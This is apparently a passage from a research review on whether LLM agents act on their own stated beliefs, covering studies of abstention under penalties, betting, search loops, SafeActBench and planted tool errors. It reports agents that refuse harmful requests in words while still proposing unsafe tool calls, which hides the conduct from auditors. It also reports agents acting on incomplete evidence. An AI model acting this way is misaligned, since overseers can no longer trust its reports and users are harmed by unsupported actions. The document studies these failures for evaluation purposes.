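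As noted earlier, agents that noticed missing gene data often answered anyway when the menu had no option for insufficient data, and Sobotka and colleagues found a bias towards actions labelled A. Habit is another possible cause. *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, by Co and Konuganti, uses a chess variant with the same notation as ordinary chess but very different rules for captures. An agent that recognises a capture as bad under the new rules and makes it anyway may be repeating a move that works in ordinary chess.

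### Penalties for wrong answers

To test whether costs explain a mismatch, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models what a mistake would cost. A model could answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ between 0.1 and 100. As in the refund case, the penalty sets a decision threshold, and a model with confidence c should answer only if

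c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 0.5 when λ is 1, 0.91 when λ is 10, and 0.99 when λ is 100.

Whatever the penalty, the ten models almost never abstained, and their reported confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51% when the penalty was 10 or more. Its decisions agreed with the threshold only 19% of the time.

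Some of these mismatches are small. GPT-4.1-mini's decisions agreed with the threshold 15% of the time, but in the other cases its confidence was on average 0.07 away from the threshold. A model that reports 90% for any fairly high confidence would produce this result. GPT-5-nano's average distance was 0.46, which is too large for such rounding to explain.

The available options cannot explain the results, because the models could always abstain. The stated penalties cannot justify the answers either, but the models may have weighed the outcomes differently. A model that gives great weight to producing an answer would behave the same way. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's true confidence may fit its decisions better than its reported confidence does. At the highest penalty, the models would then have been at least 99% sure of answers that were mostly wrong.

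### Bets and searches

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for the probability of future events and then, in a separate conversation, had them bet on the same events. The betting prompt gave the market's probability, for example 45.4% that a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. A model should bet "yes" if it thinks the event is more likely than that, and "no" otherwise. No model bet in line with the probability it had given more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time.

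The researchers first checked that the models could do the task by having them bet on a fair coin at unfair odds. Six of the seven always chose the right side. But a model that mistakenly bets on the more likely outcome regardless of the price could pass this check, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and the market gives it 0.7, the better bet is "no", even though the event will probably happen.

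The models may also have formed a new belief in response to the betting prompt, which told them to make their own estimate first. Their bets under two different betting goals were on the same side about 90% of the time, so the bets weren't random. If a model moved its estimate only part of the way towards the market's probability, its bet would get smaller but would not change sides. To find out whether the belief changed, an evaluator could compare each bet with an estimate from the same response.

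In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues gave the models trivia questions and a search tool, and told them to search only if they were unsure. Because models may weigh the drawbacks of searching differently, they assumed no particular threshold for "unsure" and checked only whether models searched less often as their reported confidence rose. For most models the relationship was moderate, and for some combinations of model and confidence measure it was close to zero. The models again reported their confidence in a separate conversation, so the difference in context could explain part of the result.

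### Searching a source already judged useless

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of separate conversations. The researchers gave agents a search tool and up to eight actions to answer questions that needed facts from two paragraphs. In some runs the tool failed and returned paragraphs that belonged to other questions. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless.

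The agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 questions at that point. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right, apparently from memory.

Judging a result useless is not the same as believing that the search should stop, since the next query might work. The researchers therefore also asked agents for their chances of success if they answered now and if they continued. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. The original prompt could still have made further searching look reasonable, because it gave no limit on actions and did not say that an unanswered question counted as wrong. The researchers tested several changes to it:

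| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Permission to answer from memory | Two of the three smaller models barely changed, and Qwen3-8B often answered before it had seen any real result |
| A stated limit, and a warning that no answer counts as wrong | The smaller models mostly answered at the last step, and waited until step 16 when the limit doubled |
| A rule to answer after five useless results | Two of four open models followed it, and only partly |
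| A running count of useless results | The smaller models still did not stop because of the count |
| A harness that allowed only an answer after five useless results | Success with a failing tool rose for every model |

Zhang and colleagues investigated what caused an agent to stop by comparing runs at the same step. In one group, the agent had judged every result useless. In the other, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. If agents stop because useless results have piled up, they should stop more often in the first group, but none of the four open models did so with the original prompt. Stopping more often in the second group is not necessarily a fault, because an agent that has found something useful has more reason to answer. But a further analysis that allowed for this found that each additional useless result made the smaller models slightly less likely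 to answer.

A reluctance to answer without evidence may explain some of the searching. When the researchers added a slower backup search tool, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to it after the first useless result, so these models could act on their judgement when that meant searching elsewhere. Llama-3.1-8B had switched tools on only 17% of questions by its fourth action, so it also had trouble leaving the first tool. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that decided when to stop partly from the evidence without being prompted to.

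### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent can also contradict what it says it will do. In *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) observed agents that refused a request in words while still proposing an unsafe tool call. Blocking the calls did not always stop the agents from proposing more after the refusal. An auditor who read only the conversation would conclude that these agents had complied with the policy.

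In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured a related failure in five open models. They wrote each harmful request in matched versions, including one for an ordinary chat and one for an agent with tools, such as a function for changing a student's grade. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call in the agent version.

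The models refused in a chat without tools and acted in a separate run with tools, where the wording was different and named specific tools. This difference in context is an obvious explanation, and the models' activations give it some support. In four of the five models, a signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were present. Restoring the signal to its level in the chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

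Instructions also affected the rate. When the system prompt included safety reminders instead of a neutral role description, the rate fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. The results of Yu and colleagues are harder to attribute to context, because their agents produced the refusal and the proposal together.

### Market data and unpredictable questions

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) argues that a professional-looking display of data can change an agent's action while barely changing its belief. Twelve models played an analyst's assistant whose client wanted to know whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The outcome is close to a coin flip, and the price rose in half of the 40 cases. The models could give the client their "best directional probabilistic call", search the web, or decline on the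 grounds that nobody can reliably predict the outcome. Aggarwal counts giving a call as commitment and treats declining as the correct action.

| What the model saw | Commitment |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of technical indicators (numbers that traders calculate from past prices and volumes) | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

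The stated probabilities were on average 4.7 percentage points from 50% with the question alone and only 7.7 points from 50% with the full panel.

The full panel might have prompted more calls because it contained useful information. Aggarwal tested this in a separate experiment with 24 events by replacing the panel's numbers with the same asset's numbers from another date.

| Panel | Commitment |
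|---|---|
| Short, with real numbers | 24.5% |
| Full, with real numbers | 37.6% |
| Full, with six indicators from an earlier date | 38.3% |
| Full, with every number from another date | 36.8% |

The paper sometimes describes the short panel, which included prices and two indicators, as no panel. The false panels were as effective as the real one at getting the models to commit, so any accurate information the real numbers gave about the future does not explain why the models committed.

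Aggarwal concludes that the authority of the packaging prompts the action, which is more than the experiment shows. The false numbers were plausible and consistent with one another, so an agent could not tell they were false and had good reason to treat them as real. They also looked like evidence, for example of a falling price, and the models' calls tended to follow recent trends. A professional appearance is not enough on its own, because the panel for the wrong asset looked just as professional and prompted almost no calls.

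The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Three Claude models account for nearly all of the effect in the second experiment. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, committed on 4% of the short panels and 63% of the full ones. Three other models committed almost every time, and four never did, although one of these mostly gave unreadable output. On another set of questions, about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, Claude Haiku 4.5's commitment rate fell from 46% to 0% with the fullest panel, while Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 13% to 86%.

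### When a probability near 50% counts as acting

A model that chooses to give a call and then states a probability of 50% counts as committed, although it tells the client much the same thing as a model that declines. When Aggarwal counted only calls at least 15 percentage points from 50%, commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 7.5%. About 86% of the commitments were probabilities between 35% and 65%. The client had asked for a forecast and the menu offered a probabilistic one, so a number near 50% was a reasonable reply.

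In pilot runs, the effect disappeared when the prompt explained that 50 meant a coin flip or offered "unknowable" as an option. Aggarwal left such wording out of the main experiment.

The evidence that beliefs did not change is also weak. The prompt asked for a probability only if the model chose to make a call, so the average for the bare question seems to come from the few responses that did, and does not show what the other models believed. In a separate test on cryptocurrency prices, belief changed along with action, as measured by how much of an edge models reported having in predicting the outcome. As the number of indicators rose from zero to seven, the rate of making a call rose from 0% to 50% and the average reported edge rose from 2.0 to 14.1.

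Aggarwal's best evidence of unused judgement comes from asking models to decide first whether the question was predictable. With the full panel, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time and committed in fewer than 1% of those cases. The instruction reduced overall commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. Aggarwal infers that the models already had the judgement but did not use it. However, the instruction may have prompted them to form the judgement, and they almost always acted on it once they had stated it.

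There is still some reason to worry about the calls. Their average squared error was 0.281, worse than the 0.250 from always saying 50%, so the client would have been better off without them. But there were only 40 cases and the models usually agreed with one another, so the poor result could be due to a period in which price trends happened to reverse. In another test, six open models reported almost no predictive edge for 89% of their commitments. That is a mismatch if a model with no edge should decline, but not if the client wants the odds.

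### Baselines for strategies that need no understanding

A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on a test of only unpredictable questions. Aggarwal therefore added questions that the same kind of panel could settle, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. Each of the 12 models received 72 of these questions. The models declined none of them and made one error in total. This shows that they could read the panels and were not generally reluctant to answer. The added questions don't test much else, because they only required looking up and comparing numbers.

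With both kinds of question, an evaluator can score how well a model tells them apart:

J = Pr(decline | unpredictable) − Pr(decline | answerable)

Aggarwal then calculated what several simple strategies would score, which is a useful check on any evaluation.

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| Decline every question | J = 0 |
| Answer every question | J = 0 |
| Answer "no" to every question | 72.5% correct on the answerable stock-market questions |
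| Decline every question about the future | J = 1 |
| Decline every question that contains the word "will" | J = 1 |

The questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather were flawed, as the perfect scores show. Every unpredictable question contained "will" and no answerable one did, so a model could score highly without judging whether anything was predictable.

To separate unpredictability from the future tense, Aggarwal wrote answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and unanswerable questions about the present, such as what number a covered die shows. A small model that Aggarwal had trained to decline unpredictable questions declined all the unanswerable questions about the present and none of the answerable ones about the future. If the model had been following a rule based on the future tense, it would have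 done the opposite. But when the response format left no room for reasoning, the model declined only 20% to 28% of the unanswerable questions about the present.

The same check weakens one of the conclusions about penalties. Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to each model's reported confidence and made the model abstain below it. On the exam with high penalties, this raised GPT-5-nano's score from −0.69 to −0.004. They interpret such gains as evidence that the reported confidence is useful. But abstaining from every question scores 0, which is higher than all ten models' scores even with the threshold applied. Abstaining more often could have produced the gains even if the confidence reports were uninformative.

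Command R had the lowest rate of unsafe calls after a refusal in chat, but it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. An agent that never used its tools would have had a perfect safety score. Anyone evaluating the refund agent likewise needs to include some cases where passing the decision to a human is wrong.

### Decisions that follow the reports

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that models' decisions fitted their own estimates of success quite well. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for a programming task. The model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, and they chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half. They ran 512 of these sequences.

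All the models overestimated their chances of success, even after repeated failures. Given those estimates, though, their decisions were close to what would maximise expected utility. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident, kept accepting contracts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made money, although its estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate. The researchers attribute this to risk aversion.

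A bad action can thus follow coherently from a bad belief. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) gives an extreme example from a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing a secretly chosen piece. One model captured a piece 62 times after giving it at least about a 50% chance of being the right one, and was correct once. Capturing was sensible given that belief, so it was the belief that needed correcting.

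Several differences in design help to reconcile the results on contracts with the mismatches in the other studies.

| Study | Where the model reported its belief | What counted as a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Alongside the decision | Answering or abstaining on the wrong side of the threshold set by the penalty |
| Pal and colleagues | In a separate conversation | Betting on the wrong side, or searching without regard to confidence |
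| Zhang and colleagues | In a copy of the run | Continuing to search after repeated useless results |
| Aggarwal | Alongside the decision, if it gave a call | Giving any call on an unpredictable question |
| Barkan and colleagues | Alongside the decision | Choices that do not fit a utility function estimated for the model |

The size of the penalty probably matters most. A contract that pays $1 and costs $1 corresponds to λ = 1, with a threshold of 0.5. Wang and colleagues also found that confidence and decisions agreed well at penalties of up to 5 and stopped agreeing only at 10 and above. If an overconfident model answers everything, its decisions will fit a low threshold even if they don't depend on its confidence. The models in the contract study, however, declined some contracts, and their estimates predicted which ones.

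Barkan and colleagues also scored the decisions more leniently, estimating each model's attitude to risk from its own choices so that a cautious model could still count as rational. Wang and colleagues held every model to the penalties in the prompt. If they had instead estimated how much each model valued giving an answer, always answering might have looked rational too.

Asking for the estimate and the decision together removes the difference in context that affects the betting study. Joshi found that testing models on isolated chess positions overstated their performance in real games by 28 points for one configuration and 41 for another. But even when an estimate and a decision made together agree, the belief may not have guided the decision. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, report their confidence,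 and then decide whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Their reported confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. A model might therefore report a high chance of success partly because it is inclined to accept the contract.

The choice of models explains less. Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models are generally more consistent, but Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. The kind of action may matter more. Accepting and declining a contract are equally explicit choices, while abstaining from an exam question or abandoning a search may go against what a model has learned to do.

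An evaluator could separate the effects of penalty and habit by offering the same contracts with a $10 penalty for failure. If models then declined whenever their estimate was below 0.91, that would show that severe penalties can influence them, and a habit of answering would become a better explanation of the exam results. If they kept accepting contracts at lower estimates, the problem would be how they respond to severe penalties in general.

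## Judging an action by the evidence gathered before it

An agent's reports, choices, activations and written reasoning all leave room for dispute about what it believed. An evaluator can instead check whether the agent had observed every fact its action required. To refund C2, the agent needs to know that C2 is a duplicate and eligible for a refund, and that the amount is right. Each fact is established evidence if the agent observed it about C2 itself before calling the refund tool.

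Rabinovich and colleagues used a simple form of this test when they searched for airline bookings that agents had changed without a required lookup. Lin and colleagues built a stricter version into the benchmark SafeActBench, which also checks that each fact concerns the right object and that later actions use the results of earlier ones.

### How SafeActBench scores a run

SafeActBench has 656 cases in six fields, including customer service, finance and law, and healthcare. They fall under five protocols.

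| Protocol | Cases | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy | 86 | Judge whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action, without carrying it out |
| V0 | 175 | Investigate, then stop without acting |
| V1 | 131 | Gather the evidence and take one correct action |
| V2 | 132 | Take two or more actions in a fixed chain |
| V3 | 132 | Take two or more actions in any order that respects their dependencies |

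Legacy cases need only a correct judgement. In the other four protocols, scoring works as follows:

1. **List the requirements.** The authors of a case write down the facts that each action requires. The agent never sees this list. A V1 case needs between six and seven lookups on average.
2. **Fill in the ledger.** Software goes through the trajectory and enters each fact the agent observed in an Evidence Ledger, together with the tool call that returned it and the object it describes.
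3. **Apply the support rule.** An action a has support only if the agent established every requirement r on its list R(a) beforehand:

   Supported(a) ⇔ for every r in R(a), r is established before a

4. **Check the action itself.** The tool, the target and the arguments have to be the right ones.
5. **Score the case.** The run succeeds only if it meets every condition of its protocol.

Suppose the refund agent opens the record for C1, sees $49.99, and refunds $49.99 on C2 without opening C2's record. The refund goes through and the amount is correct, so a check of the shop's database would pass this run. The refund is still unsupported, because the ledger contains an amount for C1 and none for C2, and the agent had no way of knowing that the two matched.

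The same rule covers chains of actions. An agent that has to send the customer the refund number must first issue the refund and then send the number the refund tool returned, R42. The rule also covers decisions not to act. In a V0 case, an agent that declines a refund without looking anything up fails because it has not established a reason for declining.

Software scores the actions without using a language model, which avoids the problems with model judges described earlier. Lin and colleagues had reviewers examine 300 actions from agents' runs, and the reviewers disagreed with the software on only five. The lists of requirements are more open to dispute, since Lin and colleagues decided what each action needs. When two annotators independently assessed 120 cases, they agreed on 93% of judgements about whether a requirement was necessary.

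An agent can fail a case without doing anything dangerous. In one V0 case, Claude Opus 5 looked for proof that a customer had cancelled a subscription, found none, and issued no refund. It still failed because it reported the request as blocked, when it should have deferred the request for lack of proof.

### Judging an action is easier than carrying it out

Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in both a shared harness called Inspect and the harness associated with the model, such as Claude Code for Claude Opus 5. The ten combinations succeeded on 38% to 67% of all cases. Most scored above 90% on the Legacy cases and far lower on the rest.

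The Legacy cases might be easier, so the researchers tested three combinations on 100 V1 cases in two ways. In the static version, the agent received all the evidence and a proposed action, and judged whether the action was permitted. In the interactive version, it had to find the evidence and carry out the action itself. Static accuracy was between 95% and 99%, and interactive success was between 28% and 52%.

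Every proposed action in the static version was valid, so an agent that approved everything would have scored 100%, but the three combinations rejected all 24 invalid actions in a separate check. A further experiment tested this more thoroughly with 33 tasks, each of which had three versions, in which the correct decision was to allow, block or defer the action. The agent received the proposed action in both settings, and in the interactive setting it also had to find the evidence. The table shows the advantage of static over interactive testing in each experiment, in percentage points.

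| Model and harness | Agent constructs the action | Agent receives the action |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Inspect | 43 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 in ZCode | 66 | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 in Inspect | 69 | −10 |

The reversal in the last row coincides with GLM giving 23 invalid static answers but only one invalid interactive answer. The gap still shrank sharply for all three combinations. One reason may be that constructing an action is harder than judging one. Another is that the second experiment scored only the decision, so an agent that decided correctly on incomplete evidence received full credit. The large gap in the first experiment therefore shows that good judgement of a prepared case does not predict a sound run, but not which part of the run is hard.

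### Acting too early

The ledger is a better indicator of where runs go wrong. In V1 runs where the agent tried to act, it did so before the evidence was complete 37.0% to 66.9% of the time, depending on the model and harness. When it waited until the evidence was complete, the run succeeded 93% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten model-harness combinations and 83% of the time in the tenth. Agents may have finished their investigations more often in easy cases, so making them finish every investigation might not raise success to the same level.

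An agent can gather all the evidence it needs and still act incorrectly. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol read the identifier of a bibliography it had to submit, then submitted a different identifier. Chains of actions add more ways to fail. In 12% to 80% of V2 runs, the agent reached at least one action with a requirement still missing, and in 12% to 33% it did some of the work but did not complete it correctly.

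Two studies of simulated customer service also found that agents often act before making the necessary checks. Rabinovich and colleagues found that agents most often failed to check whether a flight was available before moving a customer onto it. *PolicyGuide*, which studies a guard that inspects changes before they go through, found that an unguarded agent made 25% of its changes in passing airline runs without a required lookup, and 48% in passing retail runs. These rates are not directly comparable with SafeActBench's, which include failed runs and depend on how many facts each case requires.

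An agent can be right to skip a lookup. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that checking a fact is worthwhile only if the result could change what the agent does. For example, the refund agent might put the probability of a duplicate at 0.9 and have a threshold of 0.25 for issuing a refund. If another lookup could bring the probability no lower than 0.5, the agent would issue the refund either way. SafeActBench would still fail it for omitting a required lookup. That is fair if the shop's policy requires the check, because the agent then has no say in whether the check is worthwhile. Without such a policy, the support rule can be stricter than good decision-making requires.

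### What the harness changes

On the 570 cases outside the Legacy protocol, four of the five models did 3 to 5 percentage points better in their own harness than in Inspect, while GLM did 7 points worse. Only the differences for DeepSeek and GLM were clearly larger than chance would explain.

Agents with similar success rates can behave differently. On V1 cases, GLM failed about 68% of the time in both harnesses. In ZCode, it acted too early in 66% of runs and almost never failed to act. In Inspect, it acted too early in 29% and took no action in 37%. A developer who looked only at the success rate would miss that the agent issues unsupported refunds in ZCode and often leaves customers without an answer in Inspect.

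Lin and colleagues also had agents keep their own ledger. Before acting, an agent had to choose which questions to investigate and cite the evidence for its decision. On V1 cases, this raised success from 53% to 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 59% to 79% for Qwen3.8-Flash. But on V3 cases, GPT's success fell from 64% to 33%, partly because more of its runs did not finish, and Claude's fell from 66% to 39% although all its runs finished. Keeping track of evidence seems to help some agents with a single action, but the extra procedure can hinder them on longer tasks.

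### Having the evidence and relying on it

An agent can pass SafeActBench without using the evidence it gathered. For example, the refund agent would pass if it opened C2's record but based its decision on what the customer said. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their analysis "captures observable support rather than internal reliance".

They therefore tested how agents respond when the evidence changes, much as the paired variants do for the single-cell questions. In 43 V1 cases, they made one decisive record unavailable. The rate at which the three tested agents acted fell by 37 to 45 percentage points, so the record did affect their behaviour, but the agents still acted in about half of the cases. In 22 of the cases, the researchers instead changed a record so that it ruled out the action, and the rate fell by 55 to 70 points.

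In 65 of the 66 runs where the agent acted without the record, it had already called the tool that would normally return that record. This doesn't prove that the agent noticed the record was missing, because it may have called the tool for something else.

The researchers then kept the record unavailable and varied what the agent was told. The table shows how many of the 43 cases each agent acted in.

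| Condition | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record unavailable | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Agent also receives a package of the relevant tool results | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Requester says the missing record was checked and is satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| System warns that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |

The evidence package had a clear effect only on Qwen. The requester's assurance made all three agents much less likely to act. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a response to the conflict between the assurance and the evidence. But the assurance also identified the record that mattered, and that alone may have led the agents to notice that the record was missing. The general warning, which named no record, made little difference.

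A claim can have the opposite effect when the agent has not yet looked anything up. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a customer who requests a clinic appointment and mentions being a Gold member, a status that lowers the price. Nearly all agents accepted the claim without looking up the membership.

### Whether the contrary evidence arrived in time

The order of events also matters when researchers plant an error to see whether an agent will catch it. Suppose the refund tool reports success although no refund has gone through, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. The agent ignored evidence if it had already seen that C2 was still unrefunded, but if it never checked the account again, it only trusted its tool. An evaluator would be wrong to count the second case as "believed the error despite contrary evidence."

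He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, set out what has to be true before a test can support that claim. First, something the agent saw has to count as valid counterevidence, which means meeting five conditions:

| Condition | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| Its source has at least as much authority as the source of the error | The account record, not the customer's impression |
| It concerns the same object | C2, not C1 |
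| It concerns the same state or request | The agent read it after the refund attempt, not before |
| The researchers did not alter it to match the error | The account still shows C2 as unrefunded |
| It is enough to contradict the error, given what the agent knows | The agent can tell that a successful refund would appear there |

Second, the counterevidence must arrive (at step T_E) before the agent first uses the affected fact (at step T_S), so the test requires T_E < T_S.

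He and colleagues planted four kinds of error in retail and airline tasks from τ-bench and recorded 1,191 runs by five models. They included a case only if the agent could have found the counterevidence in time using its ordinary tools. In one kind of error, the tool reported a successful change to a reservation that had not changed. In the 141 runs of the main analysis, agents relied on the false report 101 times. The researchers' figures can be broken down by when the counterevidence arrived:

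| Counterevidence | Runs | Relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| Only after first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

The error spread 72% of the time overall, but the rate at which agents relied on it despite timely counterevidence was only 30%. This second rate also combines very different models. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and was misled once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never reread it and was misled in all 30, so we can't tell from its results how it would have handled the contradiction.

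The agents themselves decided whether to check, so the comparison between rows is not controlled. But the researchers also removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation. Runs with timely counterevidence then fell from 54 to 0 out of 115, and runs that relied on the error rose from 76 to 115.

In another kind of error, the agents had the conflicting evidence before they acted. The researchers changed the return date of a round trip so that it conflicted with the outbound flight, and the same tool result contained both dates. The agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs.

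Evaluations need to measure later corrections separately. In 26 of the 27 runs where the counterevidence came too late, the agent no longer endorsed the false report by the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where the agent had ignored timely counterevidence, it still endorsed the report at the end. A change of mind also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as telling a customer that a flight has changed.

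Language models cannot yet reliably reconstruct this timing. Two automated methods that used them found the exact step where the agent first relied on a planted error in only 49% and 51% of runs, even though both methods had a description of the error.

### Which sources may decide an action

An agent can have an accurate fact in its context before it acts, but from a source it isn't allowed to rely on for that decision. Whether a source is authoritative is separate from whether it is reliable. For example, a customer may be honest about the amount of a charge, but the shop's policy may require the agent to base the refund amount only on the billing record.

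*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assigns this authority separately for the choice of tool and for each argument. An old address in an email agent's memory is irrelevant to whether the agent should send an email, but the agent could put it in the recipient field instead of the correct address. In the refund case, the customer's message can establish that the customer wants a refund, but the amount has to come from the record.

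To test whether models respect such limits, the researchers added one statement to the prompt and changed only its label, from a trusted current record to an untrusted external note. The task, wording, position and source policy stayed the same. They tested five open models on 450 tasks. Changing the label altered the model's choice in 1.7% of comparisons when the statement supported the correct action, and in 5.4% when it suggested a different action.

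A model that ignored the labels entirely would never change its choice, so a changed choice is not in itself a fault. Relabelling a competing statement as untrusted changed the model's choice from wrong to right in 4.0% of comparisons and from right to wrong in 1.2%. Error rates show more directly whether untrusted statements influence actions. Models chose wrongly 6.7% of the time with no added statement and 9.5% of the time with an untrusted competing one. With an untrusted supporting statement, they chose wrongly 6.0% of the time, so the presence of extra text alone does not explain the rise. The models gave less weight to untrusted statements but did not disregard them.

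Good evidence can hide the influence of a source that the model should not act on. In one task, the user allowed two bags, but an outdated preference listed four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the user's instruction, it chose four, and when they also removed the outdated preference, it chose two again. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons. Some of the shortened prompts may not have contained enough information to settle the answer, so these errors may not all be failures to respect authority.

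These rates come from tasks written to contain competing statements, so they are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary use. The authority labels were also text in the prompt, whereas a working agent may have to infer a statement's authority from the tool that returned it. Deciding which sources have authority is difficult. When outside annotators relabelled a sample, their consensus matched the researchers' labels 79% of the time.

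An explicit policy on which sources may determine the choice helps some models. With an untrusted competing statement present, the policy lowered the error rate from 14.9% to 9.5%. It reduced Mistral-Small-3.2's error rate from 20.8% to 2.7% but did not help DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which chose wrongly about 28% of the time with the policy and 27% without it.

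## Designing one evaluation that scores each stage

An evaluator can combine most of these methods in a single test of the refund agent. The agents, cases and numbers in the following example are invented.

The test uses 100 accounts, each in three versions. In the intact version, the shop has charged a customer twice for the same order, and the agent should refund C2. In the withdrawal version, C2's order number is missing, so the agent should pass the case to a human. In the flip version, the two charges have different order numbers, so the agent should decline the refund. An agent that always refunds, always declines or always passes the case to a human gets exactly a third of the cases right.

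The evaluator scores three things in each run:

- **Source:** Software checks whether the agent opened C2's record before its final action. The evaluator also compares the versions to see how often a changed order number changed the agent's conclusion.
- **Belief:** Just before the final action, the evaluator copies the run and asks the copy whether C2 is a duplicate, a separate purchase or impossible to classify, and how probable a duplicate is.
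- **Action:** Software checks the shop's database for a refund of the right charge and amount, or for a referral or refusal where one of those is correct.

### Two agents with the same score

Agents A and B each refund C2 correctly in 60 of the 100 intact cases. Each row of the table counts only the runs that passed the row above.

| Stage (invented numbers) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Opens C2's record | 95 of 100 (95%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |
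| Concludes that C2 is a duplicate | 90 of 95 (95%) | 62 of 65 (95%) |
| Refunds C2 correctly | 60 of 90 (67%) | 60 of 62 (97%) |

Each agent's three rates multiply to 60%. Agent A loses 30 cases after reaching the right conclusion, so its developer should look at what happens between the conclusion and the refund call: the instructions about when to refund, the downsides the prompt implies, and the options the agent has. Agent B loses 35 cases because it never opens the record. A harness that blocks refunds until the agent has looked up the charge might help B a lot, but it could recover at most five cases for A.

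The table does not account for agents that act correctly by luck. A real agent would sometimes refund C2 correctly without opening the record, or after concluding that C2 was a separate purchase. The evaluator should count those runs separately, because including them would inflate the last row.

### Why the stage rates compare different cases

Agent A's 67% comes from 90 cases and agent B's 97% from 62, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. Suppose that A's 90 cases include all 62 of B's. In the other 28, the customer paid partly with a gift card, so the refund has to go out in two parts. These accounts also have long histories, and B stops searching before it finds the record. If A refunds correctly in 60 of the 62 shared cases and in none of the other 28, the two agents are equally good at acting on a correct conclusion in the shared cases, and B's rate is higher only because it never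 reached the other 28.

The remedy is to start every agent at the same stage of the same 100 cases. To measure belief, the evaluator supplies a run in which the lookups have already returned both records, then asks for the agent's conclusion. To measure action, the evaluator also supplies the correct conclusion and lets the agent continue. Gogleva and colleagues used the belief test when they gave seven models the same experimental records. The gap between the best and worst diagnosis rates was smaller than when each model ran its own experiments, so part of the original difference came from the evidence each model had collected.

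For the two refund agents, the results might look like this:

| Measurement on all 100 intact cases (invented numbers) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Opens C2's record without help | 95 | 65 |
| Concludes correctly when given the records | 94 | 93 |
| Refunds correctly when also given the conclusion | 66 | 68 |

The second table shows that B has A's problem as well as its own. The first table suggested that B would succeed in about 92 cases if it always opened the record, since it passed the two later stages 95% and 97% of the time. In the second table, that figure falls to between 61 and 68, depending on how many cases have both a wrong conclusion and a wrong action. The lookup rule would barely help B until its developer also fixed the two-part refunds. If B had scored 97 in the last row, the first diagnosis would have been right.

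Multiplying the new rates is a quick check for this kind of selection. The product is 59% for A, close to its actual 60%, but 41% for B, far below its actual 60%. B's gap indicates that it mostly opens the record in cases it can also finish.

The evaluator can supply records as ordinary tool results in the agent's own run, but a conclusion is harder to supply. If the evaluator writes "C2 is a duplicate" into the prompt, the agent may take it as an instruction to refund, or may not believe it. Macar and colleagues found that sentences a model would not have written itself can have much less effect than its own. It is better to take the conclusion from another run of the same case, where the agent reached the right conclusion in its own words. The evaluator can then ask a copy of the agent what it believes. If the copy still says that C2 is a separate purchase, the test has not isolated the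 action stage.

Testing each stage with supplied inputs cannot replace complete runs. In SafeActBench, agents that judged prepared cases almost perfectly still failed about half or more of the same cases when they had to investigate and act. An agent that handles every stage well from a prepared start can still lose track of the order number over a long run, and only a complete run would reveal that failure.

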